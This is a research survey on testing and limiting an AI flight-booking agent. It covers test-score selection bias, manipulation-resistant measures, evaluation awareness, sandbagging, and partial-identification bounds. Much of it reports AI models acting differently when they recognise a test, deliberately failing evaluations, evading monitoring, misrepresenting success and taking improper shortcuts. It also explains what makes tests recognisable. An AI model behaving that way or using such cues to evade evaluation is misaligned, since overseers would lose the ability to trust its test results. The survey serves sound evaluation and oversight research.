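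A score can also mislead even if no version of the agent learns anything about the test. Suppose a developer produces 20 versions of an agent, each of which fails on 5% of bookings, and tests each version on 200 separate cases. A typical version will fail about ten times, but the luckiest of the 20 will fail only four or five times on average, an apparent failure rate of a little over 2%. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the agent will fail more than twice as often as the principal expects.

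Pass marks have the same weakness. Suppose the company accepts an agent that fails at most five of the 200 cases. A version with a 5% failure rate has a 6% chance of passing. But if the developer keeps retraining and tests 20 such versions, there is a 72% chance that at least one passes.

Estimates of *v* are no more reliable. If all 20 versions value an hour at $30, the principal values it at $40, and each estimate has a standard error of $5, there is about a 60% chance that at least one estimate will fall within $2 of the principal's value. The developer could then claim in good faith that this version matches the principal well.

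In practice the versions will differ, and the winner will probably be better than average. Its score will still tend to overstate its quality, because luck also helps a version win. The size of this error depends on how many versions the developer tried, which a principal who sees only the final report may not know.

The remedy is to test the chosen version on fresh cases that played no part in training or selection. On 200 such cases, its expected failure rate is 5% again, with the usual sampling error. If the developer sees the result, retrains and tests again on the same cases, those cases become part of the selection and no longer provide a fresh test. The principal should therefore hold back several batches of cases and keep the transcripts of each test out of the training data.

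Testing the agent on new cases of the same kind corrects for luck but not for Goodhart's law. As with an agent trained to pass consistency tests, the principal also needs to use a format the developer did not train on, such as full searches, and has to consider whether the agent would recognise it as a test.

### Measures that are costly to manipulate

Björkegren and colleagues tried to anticipate how people would respond to a measure before using it. In their model, a policymaker scores people on their behaviour, and everyone prefers a higher score. People can change their behaviour, but the cost rises with the square of the change. If the score rises by β for each unit of some behaviour, and changing that behaviour by *m* units costs *c* × *m*² ÷ 2, the person does best with

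*m* = β ÷ *c*.

If *c* were the same for everyone, all scores would rise by the same amount, and the policymaker could subtract it. But this cost varies between people. With a β of 2, someone with a *c* of 1 changes by 2 units and someone with a *c* of 4 changes by half a unit, so the first person may overtake the second without deserving to.

An ordinary estimator picks the weights that best fit behaviour in the existing data, whereas the robust estimator picks those that will fit best after people have responded to them. The robust estimator therefore generally relies less on behaviour that people can easily change, so it fits the original data worse.

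Björkegren and colleagues tested the approach on 1,557 people in Kenya, using a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones. To estimate how hard each behaviour was to change, they paid randomly chosen participants to do things such as make more calls in a week. People found it easier to change outgoing communication than incoming, and texts than calls. Simple averages were easier to shift than complicated statistics, such as how much the length of a person's calls varied.

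The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. When participants learned how the scoring worked, the standard methods performed 23% worse on average. With the robust method, the loss from this transparency was about 8%. This is good evidence that measured costs can improve a scoring rule, though the stakes were small and participants had much less practice than a borrower who applies for loans every month.

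The common alternative is to keep the scoring rule secret and re-estimate it periodically. In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found that repeated re-estimation could perform poorly and settle slowly or not at all. A principal who rewrites its test after each retraining could have the same problem, because each new test would measure how the agent responded to the previous one.

To use the robust method on a booking agent, the principal would need to know how far each measure moves when training rewards it. A developer could measure this by retraining copies of the agent, each rewarded for changing one thing: its answers to two-flight menus, the reasons it gives, or the tickets it buys in full searches. The principal would also need cases in which it knows its own loss, to check which measures still track that loss after the retraining. The Google run suggests that training can easily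 change the words in the reasoning, so they should get little weight.

These measurements would go out of date sooner than the Kenyan ones. The effort of sending a text probably changes little from month to month, but a more capable model might learn in a few training steps what an earlier one never learned. The developer would have to repeat the measurements for each new model, and perhaps for each new training method.

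A change that raises a score can also be an improvement. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of an exam that leads students to study and learn, but they leave such cases out of their model. A booking agent that responds to training by buying better tickets in real searches has improved, even if its developer only wanted a higher score. The principal therefore has most reason to distrust a higher score when the agent could have earned it without changing what it books.

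## Agents that can recognise a test

Suppose the booking agent values an hour at $40 whenever it suspects a test and at $15 otherwise. Its test answers are consistent, a logit model fits them well, and the resulting estimate of *v* is precise but wrong for every real trip. New test cases don't help if the agent recognises them too. How serious this is depends on how often the agent recognises a test and how its behaviour then changes.

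### What a passed test identifies

Santos-Grueiro turns the problem into a theorem. Let a hypothesis θ describe how an agent would behave in every possible situation. A test covers a finite set of interactions. The agent also sees a signal z that is correlated with whether it is in a test, such as suspiciously round fares, and its choices can depend on that signal:

probability of action a = π_θ(a | h, z),

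where h is the interaction so far. The signal does not have to be an announcement, or even something the agent could put into words. Any correlation will do.

Verifying θ means identifying it from the test's results. Santos-Grueiro makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible agents include some whose behaviour depends on z.
3. Two of the possible agents, θ and θ′, behave identically in the test and differently somewhere outside it.

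The proof compares the probability of each test transcript under θ and θ′. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the agent's choices, averaged over the signals that occur in tests. The evaluator's moves follow the same rules for both agents, and the agents' choices match by assumption. Every transcript, and any score computed from the transcripts, is therefore equally likely under both. Passing shows only that the agent complies under test, which is true of agents that comply everywhere and of some that don't.

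The argument relies mostly on the third assumption, which can hold even if neither agent can recognise a test. A principal who worries about untested routes can normally test them. But if the agent reacts to signs of a test, it can choose differently between the same two flights in a test and in a real booking, so testing every possible pair would not be enough.

The theorem applies equally to deceptive agents and to agents that merely generalise poorly, so it does not show that a compliant agent is deceptive. Santos-Grueiro stresses that tests are still useful because they catch agents that misbehave even when they recognise a test. The theorem also gives no probability that a particular agent is of the wrong kind, but Santos-Grueiro showed that such agents can exist by training a small language model to act one way under an evaluation notice and another way under a deployment notice. In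 related work on revealed preference, *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) shows that a chooser can mislead an observer by making slightly suboptimal choices, although that chooser hides its constraints, not its utility.

A second result limits how much an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and deployment, because the agent can react only to what it detects. If the signal carries I units of information about whether the agent is in a test (measured with natural logarithms), the probability of any action can differ by at most √(2 × I). Suppose tests and real bookings are equally common and the agent's best guess is right 60% of the time in both. Then I is about 0.02 and the limit is 20 percentage points. If the guess is right 90% of the time, the limit is 86 points, which constrains behaviour very little. Making tests harder to tell from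 real bookings therefore reduces the possible gap, even if nobody knows what the agent wants.

### How much ten passes are worth

A principal who cannot rule out that an agent complies only when it recognises a test can still estimate how likely this is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent is such a conditional complier and a 90% chance that it is aligned. An aligned agent passes 99% of tests. A conditional complier passes 99% of the tests it recognises and half of the others.

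If it recognises every test, both kinds of agent pass equally often, and no number of passes changes the 10%. If it recognises half of them, its chance of passing a test is

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745.

After ten independent passes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent is a conditional complier as

(0.1 × 0.745¹⁰) ÷ (0.1 × 0.745¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 0.6%.

That is a large improvement on 10%, but the result depends heavily on the recognition rate. If the rate is 90%, ten passes lower the probability only to 6.3%, and the principal would need about 56 passes to reach 0.6%.

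The calculation also assumes that the agent recognises each test independently of the others, which is unlikely. An agent that recognises one two-flight menu as a test will probably recognise the next. The table shows what happens if the agent has a 50% chance of recognising each test format and, once it does, recognises every test in that format.

| Number of formats | Tests in each | Probability of a conditional complier after ten passes |
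|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 5 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3% |

With a single format, a hundred passes would also leave the probability at 5.3%. The first few passes nearly rule out a conditional complier that doesn't recognise the format, but further passes cannot rule out a complier that does. One test that looks quite different, such as a full search that starts from a forwarded email, is much more informative than ten more menus.

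The 10% prior is a judgement, and so is the 50% pass rate on unrecognised tests. Researchers have at least begun to measure recognition.

### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed transcripts of other interactions to 12 language models and asked whether each transcript came from an evaluation or from real use. Of the 746 transcripts, 413 came from evaluations. Because models respond differently to different wordings, the researchers searched a list of 20 questions for the set of up to five that worked best for each model on a sample of the transcripts.

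They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored higher than its older ones. Those developers have since released stronger models, which probably score even higher.

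These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly, which they did not test. They use "evaluation awareness" to mean only this ability, whether or not the model acts on it.

It would be a mistake to use one of these scores as the recognition rate in the Bayesian formula, because the scores depend on the question asked and on the comparison transcripts. For transcripts from two of the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never gave the "evaluation" answer when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but gave it more than 89% of the time when asked where the interaction came from. In a separate experiment with six models, which model had written a real-use transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores, and all six judged those written by Claude Opus 4.5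 to be the most like real use. Comparing one agent's tests with another agent's real work therefore partly measures writing style.

The principal could mix transcripts of the booking agent's flight tests with transcripts of its real bookings and ask the agent, in new conversations, which are which. A score near 0.5 would be reassuring if the agent is trying to tell them apart. A high score would show that the agent could book differently in tests, but not that it does.

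### Whether recognition changes what they do

*A Framework for Eval Awareness* treats recognising a test and behaving differently during it as separate dimensions. Some published figures do not separate the two.

Anthropic reported that 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An AI investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The 43% therefore leaves out transcripts in which the model noticed the test and carried on as usual, so it doesn't measure how often the model recognised a test.

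It is disputed whether this is a rate of changed behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic describes the results confusingly and gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness altered behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems right, because a judge who connects a thought to a choice has not seen what the model would have chosen without the thought. The model might have thought "this is a test, so I'll be careful" and then done what it would have done anyway. Measuring the effect requires comparing the model's behaviour across cases that differ only in whether it believes it is being tested.

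peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a rough version of that comparison. The setting was a task designed to tempt a model into taking an improper shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut, no extra line | Took the shortcut, extra line |
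|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, but it comes from a couple of days' work on one environment. peralice chose that line because it had seemed the most informative in earlier work, and later dropped a title calling the model paranoid. Other results in the same post suggest the same thing. Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of runs across a set of such temptations, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, yet it still exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark. Perhaps it had become better at spotting planted temptations rather than more honest.

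*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) directly compares how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in tests and in production. The tests were matched with production cases that depended on a comparable distinction. All six models did worse in the tests than in production, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

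They then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation or an incorrect one shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions. This effect may also explain part of the Fable result, because the extra line there mentioned "agent behaviour" and so revealed both that the task was a benchmark and what it measured.

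The finding that the bare announcement had no effect fits a model that ignores tests, but it also fits one that always recognises them, because the announcement would give that model no new information. Fable 5.1's small drop is ambiguous in the same way. The effect of stating a purpose is firmer evidence, because the researchers varied the purpose themselves.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its remarks suggested that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when they suggested that the user was testing its boundaries. A simple tally would count both kinds of remark as awareness.

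The direction of the effect also varies. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which suppressing a model's awareness of testing increased covert harmful behaviour and strengthening it reduced that behaviour, so ordinary tests would make the model look too safe. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, tests made the models look less safe than they were. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* (Abdelnabi and Salem) mentions that awareness of a test could produce either error, because a model may try to pass or may comply more readily with a harmful request when nothing real seems to be at stake. A principal therefore cannot apply a standard correction, such as assuming that the true *v* is always further from $40 than the value estimated from tests.

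A booking agent choosing between two flights might value an hour of the traveller's time at $15 if it thinks the test is about saving money, but at $60 if it thinks the test is about respecting the traveller's time. The principal can check for this by giving the same menus with no stated purpose, with "this tests whether you save money" and with "this tests whether you respect the traveller's time". If *v*, the value of an hour implied by the agent's choices, barely changes, the agent's guess about the purpose probably matters little. If *v* changes from $15 to $60, the agent may simply be treating the stated purpose as an instruction, but the figure from the plain menus may still depend on a guess that the principal did not control.

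### Real bookings instead of tests

The most direct remedy is to study real work instead of tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of sessions and of misrepresenting success in about 2%, though the two groups can overlap. That is roughly 170 sessions for each behaviour, enough to estimate a rate and to read the cases. OpenAI describes pausing internal use of a model that worked on long tasks after incidents occurred, then building new tests from the failures. It found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in production.

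Studying real work avoids the artificial look of a test, but it limits the principal to the trade-offs that airlines offer, and the agent may have bought an unwanted ticket before anyone looks at the record. Estimating *v* also requires knowing which flights the agent turned down, but the record usually shows only the ticket it bought, so the principal has to arrange in advance to save the full search results. Even in real work, an agent that knows someone reviews expensive bookings may handle those bookings as it would in a test.

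Outsiders often have no production records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, consider public conversations as a substitute. These suit general chat better than flight booking, because few people publish what their booking agents did.

### Simulated deployment

A new version of an agent has no record of behaviour in deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a way to forecast that behaviour. Researchers take conversations from a recent deployment, remove identifying details, keep the beginning of each one and have the new model continue from there. Because the requests come from real users, the model is less likely to recognise a test. The rate at which it misbehaves in these continuations is a forecast of the rate after release.

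One strength of the forecast is that it can be proved wrong. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch*, the researchers tried the method on four GPT-5-series models with about 1.3 million conversations, and compared the simulated rates with real ones after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing.

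Simulation is harder for a booking agent than for a chat model. Suppose the old agent searched for morning flights and the new one searches for evening flights. The record doesn't contain the airline's reply to the new search, so the principal has to invent one. The longer the agent works, the more replies the principal has to invent, and any of them may contain an inconsistency that reveals the test.

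The recorded part of a simulated deployment may also help an agent recognise the test. Li and colleagues replaced the last few messages of real conversations with ones from another model. Even after they had replaced nine messages, the original model's style still affected how test-like the conversations seemed. An agent might notice that the earlier messages attributed to it do not sound like its own, though this experiment does not show that a model can recognise a simulated deployment.

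Simulation also assumes that people will use the new agent as they used the old one. If the new version handles group travel well, the company may start giving it group trips, which the old conversations don't cover.

In the open-weight models studied in *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. If the principal still has to write a flight-booking test by hand, a believable reason for the trip may therefore do more to keep the agent from recognising the test than a perfect copy of an airline's website.

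### Evidence from inside the model

Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns evaluators who see only behaviour. An evaluator who also records the models' internal activity may be able to tell apart two agents that act alike in a test, because they may compute their answers differently. Reading the agents' written reasoning is not enough, because a model can recognise a test and act on that without saying so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the models it studied almost never mentioned a test.

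Researchers use probes to look for signs that a model recognises a test. They record the model's internal activity on known test and non-test inputs and look for a pattern of numbers, called a direction, that separates the two. They can then add or subtract that direction while the model runs and observe what changes. Abdelnabi and Salem use this approach to increase or reduce models' test awareness. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such steering altered safety-relevant behaviour.

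The principal could estimate *v* from the same menus with and without the direction. If *v* falls from $40 to $15 when the direction is removed, the ordinary estimate is a poor guide to real bookings. If *v* stays at $40, that is useful evidence that the estimate applies to real bookings, provided the direction represents what the agent knows about testing. It might instead represent neat formatting, in which case removing it would leave the agent's recognition of the test intact. Subtracting a direction can also damage the model's general reasoning, so the analyst needs to compare the effect with that of subtracting a random direction of the same size. Different beliefs about a test's purpose also have different effects, so removing a single "test" direction may leave the belief that matters in place.

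This approach also requires access to the model's weights or a developer willing to run the experiment. Santos-Grueiro argues that internal evidence is necessary to shrink the set of indistinguishable agents, but does not claim that today's tools can guarantee anything.

### When the agent can't tell which case is real

The agents discussed so far only react to signs of a test. Economic theorists ask what a misaligned agent would do if it planned around tests, and whether the principal could use that planning.

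Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a principal who can test an agent repeatedly and keep it from knowing whether the current task is real or how many tests it has already faced. A simplified version shows why this helps. The principal runs *n* tests and deploys the agent only if it passes all of them. The agent gains only if it misbehaves once deployed. It cannot tell the cases apart, so it has to comply with the same probability *q* every time. Its chance of getting what it wants is

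qⁿ × (1 − q),

which is highest when q = n ÷ (n + 1).

| Tests | Complies in each case | Passes every test | Is deployed and misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 39% | 3.9% |
| 99 | 99% | 37% | 0.4% |

Testing here both screens out misaligned agents and disciplines those that get through. With nine tests, the misaligned agent fails at least one 61% of the time. If it passes them all, it still complies 90% of the time in deployment, because it could be in another test.

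If the agent also benefits from complying in deployment, the tests can discipline it into always complying. With nine tests, always complying is its best strategy if it gets at least a tenth as much from complying as from misbehaving. It then passes every test and books well, and the principal never finds out that it is misaligned.

The scheme weakens gradually as the agent recognises more of the tests. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, and never mistakes a real case for a test. It can then comply in the tests it recognises and misbehave more often elsewhere. With nine tests, its best plan gives it a 7.7% chance of misbehaving in deployment, twice the chance it would have if it recognised none. If it has a 90% chance of recognising each test, the figure rises to 39%, and if it recognises them all, testing achieves nothing. Chen and colleagues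 likewise find that screening still works when the agent gets partial information about which cases are real.

A language model that starts every conversation afresh has imperfect recall, unless it keeps notes or its developer trains it on transcripts of the tests. It is harder to keep the model uncertain about whether it is deployed. A cautious agent might treat everything as a test until it sees proof that a case is real. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, therefore propose making real deployment look more like a test. The theory also assumes that the agent weighs the chances of test and deployment correctly and sticks to the best plan, which is a strong assumption for a model whose choices can depend on the order of a list.

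### When an agent gains by failing

An agent may also recognise a test and fail it on purpose, which is called sandbagging. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies when evaluations remain useful against such an agent. It assumes that a capable agent can pretend to be less capable, but a weak one cannot pass tests beyond its ability. In the paper's example, the principal wants the agent's action to match the circumstances, while the agent prefers an action that differs from the matching one by some bias. The principal uses the evaluation to decide which actions to permit.

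Suppose an agent books trips under a spending cap, and the right amount to spend on a trip is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. A strong agent and a weak agent can both buy any ticket, but only the strong one can pass a difficult search test. One of them would like to overspend by $50 on every trip and the other by $200. If the principal knew which was which, the best cap would be $950 for the agent that wants to overspend by $50 and $800 for the other. Both agents would prefer the higher cap.

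If the strong agent is the less biased one, the principal can offer $950 to any agent that passes the test and $800 to the rest. The strong agent benefits from passing, and the weak agent is unable to pass. The principal does as well as if it had known each agent's bias from the start, even though both agents know they are being tested.

If the strong agent is the more biased one, the principal would want to give the lower cap to agents that pass, but the strong agent would then fail deliberately to get the $950. No pair of caps separates the two agents, so the principal has to set one cap for both, which is about $854 if the agents are equally common. Bergemann and colleagues also prove that evaluation is futile in their model when more capable agents are more biased, because the principal can do no better than offer every agent the same set of permitted actions.

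Their result depends on bias changing in only one direction as ability increases. If bias rises over some ranges of ability and falls over others, the best scheme separates some types of agent and pools others. The result also requires the principal to know beforehand how ability and bias are generally related. Test scores alone cannot reveal this, because in the unfavourable case the capable, biased agents would have deliberately scored the same as weaker ones.

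## Reporting a range and deciding what to delegate

Even after careful testing, a principal may know only that the agent's *v* lies between $15 and $45. The principal can report the whole range instead of a midpoint, along with the assumptions behind it, and look for a way of delegating that works acceptably across the range.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

Economists call this approach partial identification. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes how the analyst first finds every value that fits the data under minimal assumptions, then adds assumptions one by one and reports how each changes the range. The reward functions that fit a sequence of bookings form such a set, as do the lounge-pass values that keep an agent's regret low.

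Molinari begins with a problem that Manski studied in 1989. Researchers interview a sample of homeless people and want to know how many have a home six months later, but can find only some of them again. If they find 80% and half of those have homes, the overall rate could be from 40% to 60%, depending on how many of the other 20% have homes.

Untested bookings raise the same problem. Let *q* be the share of the agent's use that is untested, *m* the average loss on tested bookings and L the most that an untested booking could lose on average. The overall average loss then lies between

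(1 − q) × m and (1 − q) × m + q × L.

Suppose the average loss is $2 on the kinds of trips that a company has tested, and long-haul trips, a tenth of the total, are untested. The range depends on what the company assumes about them:

| Assumption about long-haul trips | Range for the overall average loss |
|---|---|
| A spending limit keeps any loss below $2,000 | $1.80 to $201.80 |
| *v* is between $15 and $45, which keeps any loss below $87.50 | $1.80 to $10.55 |
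| The average loss is at most five times that on tested trips | $1.80 to $2.80 |
| The average loss is the same as on tested trips | $2.00 |

Stronger assumptions give narrower but less believable conclusions, a trade-off that Manski (2026) calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. The assumption in the last row would be reasonable if the company had picked the tested trips at random from all its trips, but it is hard to defend when the untested trips are all long-haul.

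Critics usually complain that such ranges are too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar analysis of survey non-response in 1954, and later dismissed it for that reason. Manski replies that a wide range shows how little the data and the defensible assumptions establish, and that a decision-maker doesn't have to settle on one value before acting. The $201.80, for example, shows that the spending limit alone gives the company little protection.

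The same bound helps when a company uses an old agent's records to predict how a new one will do. If the new agent would sometimes book trains and the old one never did, the records contain no results for trains. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) fills such gaps with the lowest and highest possible outcomes.

### The range and its sampling error

The range from $1.80 to $10.55 is an identified set. It would stay that wide even if the company knew the average loss on tested trips exactly. In practice the $2 average is an estimate, so the ends of the range are uncertain too, and a confidence interval has to allow for that.

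*A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) extends the range by 1.64 standard errors at each end, instead of the 1.96 usually used for a 95% interval. The usual figure allows for errors in both directions. When the range is wide, the true value can be near only one end, so only an error in one direction could leave it outside.

If the standard error of the $2 is $0.30, each end of the range has a standard error of $0.27, and the interval runs from $1.36 to $10.99. With a hundred times as many tested trips, it would run from $1.76 to $10.59. The company should report both the range and the interval to show readers that more tests of the same kind would barely help. Testing some long-haul trips would help more.

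A very narrow range can be a warning sign. Suppose menus with high prices imply that *v* is at least $29 and menus with low prices imply that it is at most $30. An agent whose *v* rises with the prices on offer could easily produce this seemingly precise result. If the lower bound had been $31, no single *v* would fit, and the contradiction would be obvious.

### Capping the added time

The $87.50 in the table assumes that the agent may choose a flight up to 3.5 hours longer than the fastest one. The principal values 3.5 hours at $140, but an agent with a *v* of $15 values them at $52.50 and accepts the delay to save anything more than that. In the worst case it saves just over $52.50, and the principal loses almost $87.50. An agent with a *v* of $45 makes the opposite mistake and turns down savings between $140 and $157.50, which costs the principal at most $17.50.

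If the principal caps the added time at one hour, the worst loss falls to $25. But the cap also rules out some good deals, such as a flight that takes 3.5 hours longer but costs $200 less, which would leave the principal $60 better off. The agent could refer such flights to the principal, which would keep the $60 gain but take up the principal's time.

With only two features, the principal could tell the agent to value an hour at $40. A cap is useful when the agent may not follow that instruction, because anyone can check how long a flight takes. The cap also limits the damage if the estimate of *v* is wrong: an agent that put no value on time could lose $140 on a booking without the cap, but only $40 with it.

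### How different the untested trips would have to be

Sensitivity analysis works in the opposite direction from partial identification. The analyst starts with assumptions strong enough to give a single answer, then relaxes them to see when the decision changes.

Suppose that booking a trip without the agent takes $5 of an employee's time, so delegation is worthwhile if the average loss is below $5. If long-haul trips are like the tested ones, the average is $2 and the company should delegate. The decision changes only if the average loss on long-haul trips exceeds

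($5 − 0.9 × $2) ÷ 0.1 = $32,

which is 16 times the loss on tested trips. That would happen if about 35% of long-haul trips lost the full $87.50 and the rest lost $2. If half of all trips were untested, an average loss of $8 on them would be enough.

With the one-hour cap, L is $25 and the overall average loss is at most $4.30, provided the tested trips still lose $2 on average. Nothing the agent did on long-haul trips would then change the decision, as long as *v* is within the assumed range. The company would also have to count the good deals the cap rules out.

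If the agent might recognise tests and behave differently in them, all real use is effectively untested, so *q* is 1. The test results then drop out of the formula, and the average loss could be as high as L. The principal also can't rely on the tested range of *v*, so L has to come from limits on what the agent can book.

### Limiting an AI that may be misaligned

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) work out which limits on an agent are best when the principal has no evidence about its aims. In the June 2026 version, the principal decides who receives a risky treatment. Treating a patient gains 1 point if the patient benefits and loses 1 point otherwise, while not treating scores 0. The principal knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which patients. An AI can use further data to choose patients, and it either shares the principal's aims completely or wants the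 worst possible result.

The principal has two ways to limit the AI. It can fix the share of each group that receives treatment, and it can restrict how well the AI's data predict who benefits. In one of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, four-ninths of a group would benefit. For 900 patients, the best and worst results are:

| Data available to the AI | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
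| Unrestricted | 400 | +400 | −400 |
| Cannot identify anyone whose chance of benefit is below one-third | 150 | +150 | −50 |
| No delegation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, even a hostile AI has to choose patients with at least a one-third chance, so at least 50 of the 150 benefit.

The frontier consists of the pairs of best and worst results where the principal cannot improve one without worsening the other. With unrestricted data, treating fewer patients lowers the possible gain and the possible loss by the same amount, so their ratio stays at one to one. Restricting the data raises the ratio to three points of possible gain for each point of possible loss. A principal who puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case and 3/8 on the best would score −100 with unrestricted data and +25 with the restricted data. Fudenberg and Liang prove that no other combination of limits gives that principal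 a higher score.

The best restriction on the AI's data depends on whether most patients in the group would benefit from treatment. If most would not, the AI should have data that can identify patients who are sure to benefit, because an aligned AI needs it to choose well. It should not have data that can identify patients who are sure not to benefit, because a hostile AI would use it to choose badly. If most would benefit, the default is to treat everyone, and the AI should have the second kind of data but not the first.

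The principal should also rely on the AI most in groups where the success rate is close to 50%. If only 10% of a group would benefit, no restriction can guarantee that more than 10% of the treated patients do. The formulas in the paper give these thresholds for its three age groups:

| Age group | Share who benefit | Unrestricted data if the weight on the worst case is below | No reliance on the AI if the weight is at least |
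|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 28% | 90% |
| 40–75 | 70% | 35% | 71% |
| Over 75 | 10% | 45% | 56% |

The restrictions on data may be hard to apply. To be sure that nothing in a medical scan identifies patients with less than a one-third chance of benefit, the principal would need to know a lot about how scans relate to outcomes, and a capable AI might find patterns that nobody expected. The paper assumes the principal can just choose these restrictions. It also leaves partial alignment to future work. An agent that values an hour at $15 is neither fully aligned with the principal nor opposed to it, so the worst case here is too pessimistic for an agent whose *v* the principal has measured reliably.

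In the September 2025 version of the model, Fudenberg and Liang had the AI report how patients' attributes related to benefit, and the principal treated everyone whose reported chance of benefiting was at least half. Their main advice was to disclose attributes that mark out rare groups with a high need for treatment. But a hostile AI could influence how many patients the principal treated, as well as which ones. If 40% of patients would benefit, it could claim that two-thirds of a group making up 60% of patients would benefit when none of them would. The principal would treat that whole group and lose 0.6 points per patient. Fixing the treated share at 40% reduces the worst loss to 0.4. By April 2026, Fudenberg and Liang had adopted fixed shares and made the limits on data central to the model.

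### Delegating everything or only some decisions

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask how closely an agent's values must match the principal's before delegation makes sense. They also consider how accurate the agent's beliefs are and its "reach", the options and problems available to it.

Their main theorem concerns a principal who is willing to delegate every possible decision. If this principal would strictly prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the agent must prefer it too. The proof uses any disagreement to construct a decision that the principal would be wrong to delegate. If the two disagree about options A and B, the principal can imagine a choice that is between A and B when the agent has the beliefs and values that produce the disagreement, and that makes no difference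 otherwise. The argument requires that the set of possible decisions include such constructed cases and that the agent be certain of its own beliefs and values.

The standard is strict because it ignores how often a disagreement matters and how much the principal loses when it does. An agent that valued an hour at $39 would fail because it would choose wrongly at a break-even rate of $39.50, even though the principal would lose only 50 cents per hour saved. The theorem is a good reason not to hand over every decision, but it does not show that a small misalignment is dangerous.

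For a particular kind of decision, Herrmann and colleagues compare expected results over the problems likely to arise. In the earlier example with evenly spread break-even rates, an agent with a *v* of $32 lost $1.60 per booking and one with a *v* of $16 lost $14.40. If each agent finds fares $10 lower than the principal would, the saving exceeds the first agent's loss but not the second's, so only the first is worth delegating to.

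Reach can matter even when the agent and principal have identical beliefs and values. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open any of three boxes with uncertain contents, while Bob can open those three and two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to be opened, Alice earns 0.67 per box on average and Bob earns 1.90 for her, so she should delegate even if he charges up to 1.23. Bob's advantage is larger on the paper's own score, at 1.46, because that score also counts missed gains as losses. A principal deciding what fee to accept should compare average payoffs instead.

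Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected utility, which they acknowledge is rarely true of neural networks. Their comparison also requires a probability for each possible kind of agent, and a range of values does not include these probabilities.

### Expected value or the worst case

Suppose that on certain trips a flight 3.5 hours longer than the fastest one is cheaper by an amount spread evenly between $0 and $200. The principal has to decide whether the agent may book such flights. Compared with ruling them out, allowing them has these average effects:

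| Agent's *v* | Gain or loss per trip |
|---|---|
| $15 | −$10.14 |
| $23 | about $0 |
| $40 | +$9.00 |
| $45 | +$8.23 |

If every *v* from $15 to $45 is equally likely, the expected gain is $3.64 and the principal should allow the longer flights. A principal who looks only at the worst case should rule them out.

The best argument for expected value is that it uses all the evidence. A worst-case rule depends only on the bottom of the range, so one far-fetched possibility can outweigh everything else the principal knows. A principal who followed this rule consistently would give up many gains to avoid losses that almost never happen.

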